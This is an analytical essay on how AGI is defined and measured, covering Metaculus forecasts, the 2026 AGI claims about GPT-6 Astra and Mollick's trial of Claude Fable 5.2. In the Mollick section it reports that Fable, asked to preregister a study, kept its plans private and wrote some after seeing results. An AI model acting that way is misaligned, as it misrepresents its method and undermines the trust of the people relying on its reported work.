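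Comparisons with people explain failures better, as long as they report each ability separately. If a model fails five out of six freelance projects, the result doesn't show whether it misread the images, planned badly or forgot to check its work. Testing each ability in isolation could show which, but abilities are hard to isolate. A memory test with long, complicated instructions also measures reading, so a low score could come from poor memory or poor reading. The Turing test explains almost nothing about failures because it gives one verdict on a whole conversation.

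Neither kind of test works if a model has memorised the answers. Practice on similar tasks does less harm to a work test than to a test of abilities. Training a model on thousands of realistic accounting jobs will probably make it better at accounting, which is what the test was meant to measure. Training it on thousands of visual puzzles may make it good only at puzzles, so its score would be weak evidence of how it reasons in unfamiliar situations. However, a puzzle costs less to replace than a 25-hour freelance project.

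The two kinds of test also go out of date differently. Systems eventually score near the maximum on a fixed set of tasks, and jobs change, so a list of office tasks from 2026 may include work that nobody does in 2036. "Better than the median adult of 2026" can keep its meaning for longer, if researchers test enough people while they still can. But a ranking among people can't distinguish between systems that are all better than the best person. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* gives the example of chess, where Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is much weaker than the best programs. Comparisons with people therefore stay useful for longer, but once a system passes the best person, testers need harder tasks.

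Most of the cost of a human comparison comes at the start. If each of ARC Prize's 486 players had attended one session, they would have cost between $56,000 and $68,000 before bonuses, and their results can be reused for every later model. Running a model can also be expensive, and ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's attempt with the standard harness cost about $26,000. The Remote Labor Index needs people to judge each new model's work, because the automatic judge passed too many projects. Human comparisons are therefore often cheaper for ranking many models, although testing a representative sample of adults on ten faculties would cost far more than ARC Prize's players did. For a firm choosing one product, the cheapest option is a small test on the firm's own work.

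A reader who has to judge a claim of progress will usually learn more from results on specific tasks than from comparisons with people. "Better than most adults" is easy for the public to understand, but many people will take it to cover everything an adult can do. "Clients would accept about 16 of every 100 freelance projects" is harder to misread. It is also less exciting, and journalists will probably go on preferring comparisons with people.

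### How the two kinds of test overlap

Many tests mix the two approaches. GDPval uses tasks from real jobs but compares the results with an expert's. METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long people take to do it. ARC-AGI-3's tasks are games, but its scores depend on how many moves people needed.

A test designer makes two independent choices. The first is whether to pick tasks because people get paid for them or because they isolate an ability. The second is whether to report the share of tasks a system completes or how it compares with people.

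| | Result given as a share | Result given as a comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks taken from paid work | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
| Tasks chosen to isolate an ability | Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability score | Burnell and colleagues' profile |

Most of the advantages above come from the choice of tasks. A test of real work predicts usefulness no matter how the tester reports the score. But the ceiling comes from ranking a system among people, so it would limit a test of accounting as much as a test of memory.

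### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

One widely quoted test of AGI mixes all of these approaches and has been running long enough to show how they age. In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict when a single system would be able to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in a text conversation;
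- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

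The system also has to be unified, which rules out four separate programs presented as one. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four criteria. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the game. All three claims are less certain if the criteria are read strictly.

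GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, but the interrogators were students and online workers who mostly made small talk. Metaculus's administrators read the Loebner criterion as requiring competent judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that this criterion would be the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which the system faces an opponent. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so no system can now settle the matter by winning the prize.

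A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. The question's suggested test is Winogrande, a harder collection on which GPT-3 scored about 78% and GPT-4 scored 87.5%, according to OpenAI. Both scores are below 90%. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and today's best would almost certainly pass, but developers have largely stopped publishing Winogrande scores because they are no longer interested in the test.

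The SAT criterion required a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. Current models clearly have the skill. In November 2026, NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reported that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But the criterion also limits the training data to ten SAT exams, which is harder to satisfy. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, which contains many SAT papers, and they rarely publish a list of what they used. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might therefore fail this criterion because its training data included too many SAT papers.

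**Montezuma's Revenge** was a famous obstacle for early learning programs because a player earns no points until a long series of correct moves leads to the first key. Uber's Go-Explore program mastered it in 2018, but that was a narrow system that could return to saved positions. GPT-6 Astra's completion of *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, is a closer guide to current assistants. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast called CozyBlaze set it up. The model received the player's position as well as screenshots, and the game stayed paused while the model computed its next move, which took up most of the roughly 24-hour run. The extra position data would break Metaculus's rule about visual input, and CozyBlaze warns against treating the run as a benchmark. Even so, the run suggests that Montezuma's Revenge,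 an old game with 24 rooms, is well within reach.

Of the requirements, today's assistants most clearly meet the one for a unified system. The same model can solve the exam problem, explain the pronoun and describe the game. This requirement would probably have seemed the most ambitious in 2020, when different kinds of program held the records for language and games.

### Why the question stayed open

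Around July 2026, the question was still open on Metaculus, with a median forecast of September 2027 from about 1,800 people. That forecast has changed a lot over the years.

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| About 2022 | October 2042 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| About July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

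The first two dates come from The Decoder and the rest from Metaculus. The question was still unresolved in January 2026. According to Blockchain.News, Mollick said in March that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT's release.

AI has generally exceeded forecasts of particular abilities, although these dates alone might suggest that its progress since 2023 has been disappointing. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. People with the best records in predicting world events were among those who underestimated AI most. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

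Part of the explanation is that a bundle of four criteria is met only when the last one is. If each criterion had an 80% chance of being convincingly demonstrated by some date, and the four were independent, the chance of having all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. One strong model could satisfy several at once, so the chance would be higher, but it could not exceed the chance for the least likely criterion.

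Somebody also has to run the tests. The question can close after a direct demonstration, or after a credible statement from a developer that its system meets the criteria. In 2026 a developer gains almost nothing from organising a Loebner-style contest with expert judges or counting the SAT papers in its training data. The forecast therefore combines predictions about AI, about whether anyone will run the tests, and about how strictly the administrators will read rules from 2020. The median moved by more than nine months between the June and July forecasts, although the criteria had not changed.

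A developer could also close the question too easily by training one model specifically on pronoun puzzles, SAT problems, conversation and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would be a single system and could explain what it was doing, but its success would show very little about its ability to do anything else. Four criteria are too small a sample of human ability, even if each is hard when the question is written.

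### Metaculus's stronger question

The site's question about the first "general AI system" also requires one unified system to pass every test, but the tests are harder. The Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges can send images and audio files. The system must control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

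The longer Turing test is a clear improvement, because a system can't get through two hours with hostile judges on small talk alone. The exam requirement has aged badly because some of the exam's questions are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, including some where the wrong answer was marked as correct. A system might therefore miss the 75% mark despite knowing virology perfectly, or pass because it had learned the mistakes from a leaked answer sheet.

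The model car also makes the question require a body, which most definitions of AGI don't. A system could develop new theories in physics and win arguments with any expert, and the question would stay open until somebody connected the system to good enough robotic hands. The question could also close long before full AGI, since it doesn't require the ability of an Einstein or a Mozart.

Another Metaculus forecast shows how poorly these labels work as successive stages of progress. Users expected the first superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general AI system". The comparison is rough because it adds medians together and different groups of people answered the questions. Still, the obvious reading is that forecasters expect the stronger question's particular requirements, such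 as the model car, to delay its resolution.

The forecasts deserve moderate weight. In an analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, Metaculus forecasts only narrowly beat chance on questions about AI progress. Most of those questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so later forecasts may be better or worse.

### Using both kinds of test

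Burnell and colleagues call cognitive tests and trials in real use complementary. Cognitive tests can help explain why a model fails and identify what to improve, while trials in real use can help people decide where to deploy it and predict economic effects.

This is sensible, but it assumes a link between the two that nobody has yet established. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in one of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Researchers could check this by giving 20 or 30 systems both kinds of test. If a low score for planning predicted failure on long projects, even among systems with similar overall scores, the profile would be worth the considerable resources it takes. If all ten scores rose together from one model to the next, a single number would predict performance on real tasks just as well.

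### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects both fixed lists of tasks and human ability as the goal. Its four authors, who include Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that people seem general only because they can't see what they are unable to do. Evolution made humans good at tasks that helped them survive, such as walking and recognising objects. Humans find chess difficult, but computers can easily play it better than Magnus Carlsen.

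Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to an earlier version of this argument by saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In Hassabis's view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, because a brain that could in principle learn anything computable would still learn only a small part of it in a lifetime.

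The proposed alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system with SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks that no human can do. The measure of progress is how fast a system learns new skills. The number of possible skills has no limit, so on this view testing them one at a time is hopeless.

Speed of learning is worth measuring, and lists of finished skills leave it out. But the proposal has most of the problems it was meant to avoid. A tester still has to choose which new skills to teach, and LeCun and his co-authors leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. The tester also has to decide which people the system must outperform. "Fast" is unclear too, because learning could be measured in hours, examples, electricity or attempts.

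An exchange after the Riemann proof shows why that last choice matters. When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that AI still can't drive everywhere in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. NDTV quotes a user who answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. People learn far faster than machines if only the driving lessons count, but the comparison is much harder to make if everything before them counts too. ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of this problem by using unfamiliar games and counting only the moves within them. By that measure of learning speed, GPT-6 Astra already beats the typical successful player on most levels when it can keep its reasoning.

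LeCun and his co-authors also predict that specialised systems will do better than general ones. As they put it, the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. AlphaFold supports the prediction, since it was built only to work on proteins. Recent mathematics by Claude is harder to reconcile with it, because Claude is a general assistant. They allow that a general model may succeed by developing specialised internal parts, but this makes the prediction hard to test, because almost any success by a general system could count as internal specialisation.

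### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that crossing any AGI threshold would matter much by itself. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of ability leads to sudden effects on the world. Companies take years to redesign their work around a new technology, train people and find out what goes wrong, however capable the technology is. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable. If a company announced AGI, businesses and governments would have no particular reason to act differently the next day.

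They think people disagree about definitions because of this. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, but a definition has to describe the system, and the same system can have large or small effects depending on how people use it. On this view, we could call a system transformative only in hindsight.

The Metaculus question fits their argument. If an AI system met all four criteria next week, it would be hard to name a firm that should change its plans. The study in which programmers' coding activity rose far more than their software releases also supports the idea that other parts of the work limit the benefits.

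Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker where the developer of a technology is also its user. An AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise before it uses a new model in its own research. If models could do all of that research, the effects on the next generation of models might come quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and argue that people can limit that power even as the system becomes more capable. That is a reason to examine permissions and access, but the limits work only if people keep them in place. An ability therefore needs its own test if it could have such quick effects or would matter if the limits were removed.

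### Tracking named capabilities

Some forecasters have stopped predicting AGI and predict particular abilities instead. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, wrote in November 2026 that people who discuss AI timelines often have different events in mind, and that careful ones say which they mean. He distinguished AI that can do every digital task from AI that can fully automate AI research, and put the chance of the latter arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Because this forecast names a specific ability, people who disagree with the number can tell what it refers to.

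A test that names a specific ability still needs a threshold. *hurtling through 2026* reviews earlier predictions about what AI would be unable to do that year. One task was organising a child's birthday party from start to finish. The writer asked two AI models whether any system had done it and got conflicting answers. The writer also suspected that agents could manage it, but only with more setup and expense than a birthday party is worth, and the verdict was "unclear". Organising a wedding for 100 guests was easier to judge, because people would pay for such a service and the writer would have heard about one that worked.

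The party task raises the same questions as a large AGI test, including how much help the system may have and how much it may spend. But people can settle these questions one task at a time, and a dispute about parties doesn't affect the verdict on research or cybersecurity. However, a list of 50 abilities gives no simple answer to how far AI has come. Anyone who wants one has to decide how much each ability counts, which brings back a weighted task-based threshold.

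### Which test suits which decision

Someone deciding whether to buy an AI product needs a small task-based test that uses their own work and the product as sold, and that records time, cost and corrections. Whether the product counts as AGI doesn't matter. A comparison with people matters only if the buyer could hire someone instead, and it should then be with that person and include the price.

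The best starting point for forecasting jobs is a test on a large sample of tasks from whole occupations, repeated every year to show the trend. Forecasters should weight the tasks by working hours and include the untidy ones. They also need figures on finished output and on how many firms have changed the way they work, since neither kind of test measures adoption. A cognitive profile could also help identify jobs that a system is unlikely to take over. For example, a system with poor long-term memory is unlikely to take over jobs that depend on knowing last month's decisions.

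**Setting safety rules.** A single AGI threshold is a poor trigger for safety measures, because a system could become dangerous in one area long before it was general. Regulators and developers need a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework took this approach, with categories for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Testers should measure what the model can do with the best available harness, since an attacker may build one. Comparisons with people help to set these thresholds. For example, researchers can give beginners a harmless version of a dangerous task, with and without the model, and measure how close its help brings them to expert performance. The rules also have to cover what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, such as a system's tendency to take risks, because a test of ability can't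 show how a system will behave when nobody has told it what to do.

The most useful tests for directing research score each ability separately and compare the system with people where people do better. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing long-term memories, and the zero was more useful to developers deciding what to work on. Where a system outperforms everyone, comparing it with people no longer helps, and researchers need harder problems or a measure of how quickly the system learns something new.

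## Checking the AGI claims made since 2023

Since 2023, several well-known researchers and executives have announced that AGI exists, and others have replied that it doesn't. Few of them gave enough detail for anyone to check. Six questions help to find what is missing:

- Which definition does the speaker mean, and did they choose it before seeing the result?
- Which system is the claim about: one released model, several models together, or one that only its developer can use?
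- Which test did the system take, and with which harness?
- Which people set the standard, and did they take the same test?
- How often does the system succeed, and how much human help does it need?
- Who gains if people believe the claim?

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", what the systems were smarter at, and what tools they could use.

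A speaker's financial interest in a claim is a reason to look for evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the claim false. The same questions apply to denials. If the speaker doesn't define AGI, "AGI is decades away" is as uninformative as "AGI is here".

### The 2023 claim

In an early claim, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the language models of 2023 already had the key property of AGI, generality. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than a modern computer, but people could program it for many kinds of calculation.

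Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas still considers the first large language models general, even though they could barely write. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, but doing this well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so people can ask the resulting system to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

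The definition is clear, but it doesn't specify a level of performance, a group of people to compare against or a success rate. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of AI on their grid. They and Agüera y Arcas therefore largely agreed about what the models could do. A reader who took "AGI is already here" to mean that a machine could do a typical person's job would have misunderstood both sources.

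The comparison with ENIAC is also imperfect because engineers can say exactly which kinds of instruction make a computer general-purpose, and check whether a machine can follow them, but nobody has an equivalent list for intelligence. A model that will attempt any request may still fail at many.

### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made a more detailed case in the journal *Nature* in February. They started from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes how they sorted the evidence into three tiers:

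- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They didn't require the third, because few people ever make such a discovery and we still consider the rest intelligent. By the end of 2026, AI had arguably reached the third tier in mathematics, with results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

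Much of the article answers objections, usually by arguing that we wouldn't hold the same fault against a person. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several examples. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories. They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. They have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Although models don't set their own goals, an oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent.

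Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought some of these answers were too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines AGI by what humans can do, then calls it a human-centred bias to require abilities that involve a body. This is consistent only if controlling a body is not a cognitive task, and Story thinks it is one. More test results won't settle this dispute, because it is about which tasks belong in the definition.

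Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities were a fairly good guide to which of their answers were right, although users couldn't see these probabilities. Another commenter, nikolasdi, therefore went too far in arguing that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge is weak, while a language model's errors are completely unpredictable.

Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He argues that a large enough table could, in principle, list a suitable reply to every possible typed message, and so pass any typed test without being intelligent. He accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says the principle still holds. His argument is about what intelligence is, so it doesn't affect definitions of AGI that depend only on what a system can do.

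*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the article's move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" because many people use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence" and the term makes readers think of science-fiction robots. It also calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

The tiers also show what models do best, while the definition requires them to do almost everything. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. A system that can't store long-term memories can win an olympiad medal but can't learn a new job over several weeks. The evidence in *Nature* is therefore good support for weak AGI, but it doesn't show that models can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can.

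### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later say AGI was created around this time, possibly with this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

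This was Brockman's own opinion. Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. When a reporter asked whether the company was declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler. He had called it "this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

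On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era was beginning whether people dated it from "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Nobody can check Brockman's claim by testing Astra, because the claim would still hold if Astra fell short and the next model didn't.

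Huang had made similar declarations twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, noted that recent research papers contradicted him and proposed new ways to measure AGI. In September Huang didn't mention the billion-dollar company, and the AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

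Both men stood to gain from the claim. Huang's company sells the chips that trained Astra, and he promised 400,000 more in his post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

### What Astra did and what other models did

OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than Astra, so it is easy to credit Astra with results that weren't its own. In August, OpenAI said that Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Astra also helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers.

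The Navier–Stokes proof, however, came from the unreleased model. Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check, so the proof is not evidence that Astra is AGI.

Astra's results on office work were more modest. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business processes with many steps. None of these results comes with a human score for comparison, so they don't show whether Astra does the work better than an employee.

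Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61 on its general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did worse on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Astra was far better at unfamiliar games, but the other results are hard to reconcile with a claim that it crossed a threshold GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached.

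Published error rates also differed widely. OpenAI reported that Astra's rate of hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact, had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. Artificial Analysis reported a fall from 92% to 51%. The two tests evidently measure different things, and neither measures how often everyday answers are wrong.

OpenAI also changed some scores after publishing them, including the 4.2%, which it cut to 2.0% and then restored. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford, blamed "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. A different setting explains why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft to 99.9% on the website, since ARC Prize lists exactly those scores for two levels of reasoning effort. But choosing the better setting after seeing both results is a mild form of benchmaxxing.

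### Astra under the main definitions

The consultancy Forrester judged Astra against criteria it had published in August 2025, so it can't fairly be accused of choosing a definition to fit the result. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* looks for three abilities: learning new skills, working with people and other machines, and building software tools. Forrester found that Astra learned within a session but kept nothing afterwards, collaborated only in a limited way, and built its own tools.

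Forrester's evidence is thin because most of it comes from the games in ARC-AGI-3. Forrester also treats two tests as one, although Astra wrote its tools in a separate setup that let it run code. Forrester's first stage of AGI requires only that a system work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd description of general intelligence.

The table compares Astra with Forrester's criteria and other definitions. The last column is a judgment based on the published evidence.

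| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Generality, at any level | Handles open-ended requests | Met, as it was by models in 2023 |
| Worley: minimum viable AGI | A meaningful attempt at most human tasks | Works with documents, software, games and mathematics | Met |
| Chen and colleagues: first two tiers | Conversation, and expert work in several fields | Strong results in mathematics, science and programming | Probably met |
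| Forrester: competent AGI | Learning, collaboration and tool-building | Learns within a session and builds tools, but collaborates weakly | Barely met, by Forrester's own scoring |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No broad comparison with skilled adults | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on AutomationBench, with no human score | Not shown, and unlikely |
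| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Used fewer moves than the human baseline on most game levels | Shown only for these games |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in all ten abilities | No published score | Not shown, and unlikely |
| Legg: minimal AGI | No failure that would surprise us in a person | No published search for failures | Not tested |
| Huang in March 2026 | Creating a $1 billion company | No such company | Not met |
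| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten hard tasks | One or two, by Marcus's count | Not met |
| Legg: full AGI | The whole range of human cognition | No evidence of matching the best human work across that range | Not met |

Astra meets the definitions that require breadth but allow important gaps. But models from 2023 already met the least demanding of these, so meeting that definition is no reason to date AGI to September 2026. Several verdicts in the middle of the table are uncertain because nobody has run the tests.

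The AGI Society had the same difficulty when it compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. Its table cites only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for. The society also notes that some proposed aspects of general intelligence haven't been evaluated directly on Astra.

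ARC Prize, whose test produced the most striking score, wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result. But ARC Prize exists to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which gives it a mild interest in that gap persisting.

### Whether the doubters name a test

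Gary Marcus replied to Huang that declaring victory without a definition "simply muddies the waters". He names a test that a system could pass, the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then switched to the list from his bet. The dates don't support this, since the list is from December 2024 and the definition from October 2025, and both came out long before Astra. Forrester is right that some tasks are far beyond an ordinary person. Marcus also has an interest in the verdict, since he bet that AI would fall short.

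Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Looking for them could become a good test, similar to Legg's search for failures, if someone specified who would search and for how long. But Walsh gave no example, so his remark is a prediction about Astra rather than evidence. He also doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

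Rebecca Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because AGI has no definition stable enough to judge Astra by. If she is right, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either. Her argument is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but no result could change her mind until researchers agree on a definition.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, or use so much computing power to answer a simple question. He expects it to be more compact than a person, and to learn and reason better from less reading. Researchers could test this by limiting how much a system may read before an exam, but Bach gives no limit. A machine that learned better than people from less material would also be superhuman in at least that respect.

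Ben Goertzel, who had used Astra, objects mainly that it lacks a creative spark, but he gives no test for one. He also said it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. That doesn't rule out human-level AGI, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would pass most tests for it.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he had watched over it for three hours. This is useful evidence of how much help a model needs, but using it as evidence against Astra has the same fault as using the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence for Astra, because both results came from other models.

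### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick gave much more detail than Brockman or Huang when he assessed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He judged Fable to be "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

Mollick tried Fable on several long tasks. From one prompt, it worked out how to control a small keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. He asked it for a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before cities asked for bids. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to prepare the first issues. It also wrote a research paper estimating that new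 company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1.

The weaknesses Mollick found were mostly in taste and judgment. When Fable turned a famously hard 1941 course by the poet W. H. Auden into a website, the first version was accurate but joyless, and its next attempt was a children's game. The research paper ran to 182 pages because Fable added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the methods in advance, but Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

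Mollick's definition refers to experts, but he compared the business plan with the work of MBA students and the paper with that of second-year PhD students, which are lower standards. He also stopped the business before it could make or lose money, and nobody had fully checked the paper. The tests therefore show that Fable can produce promising work in many fields, but not how often that work succeeds. Mollick had access to the model before its launch, which is valuable to someone who writes about AI, though his conflict of interest is much smaller than Huang's.

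His "almost" is still more informative than "AGI has arrived", because he says what is missing. Another tester could give the next model the same tasks and see whether it detects that a course is boring or a paper is too long.

### What the AGI clause was worth

For several years, large sums of money depended on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes how Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for such a contract. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors.

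That standard is more definite than the charter's, but it measures profit rather than intelligence. A narrow system could meet it by being very good at choosing investments, and a machine as capable as any human might fail to meet it if competition kept prices low.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the process for declaring AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's rights to use the models and products would last until 2032 either way.

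This arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep making the payments until 2030, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

Brockman could therefore talk about AGI in September without affecting the contract, and he told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have required the panel to choose a standard and examine the evidence, but no such panel reviewed his claim about Astra.

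### The order to say "superintelligence"

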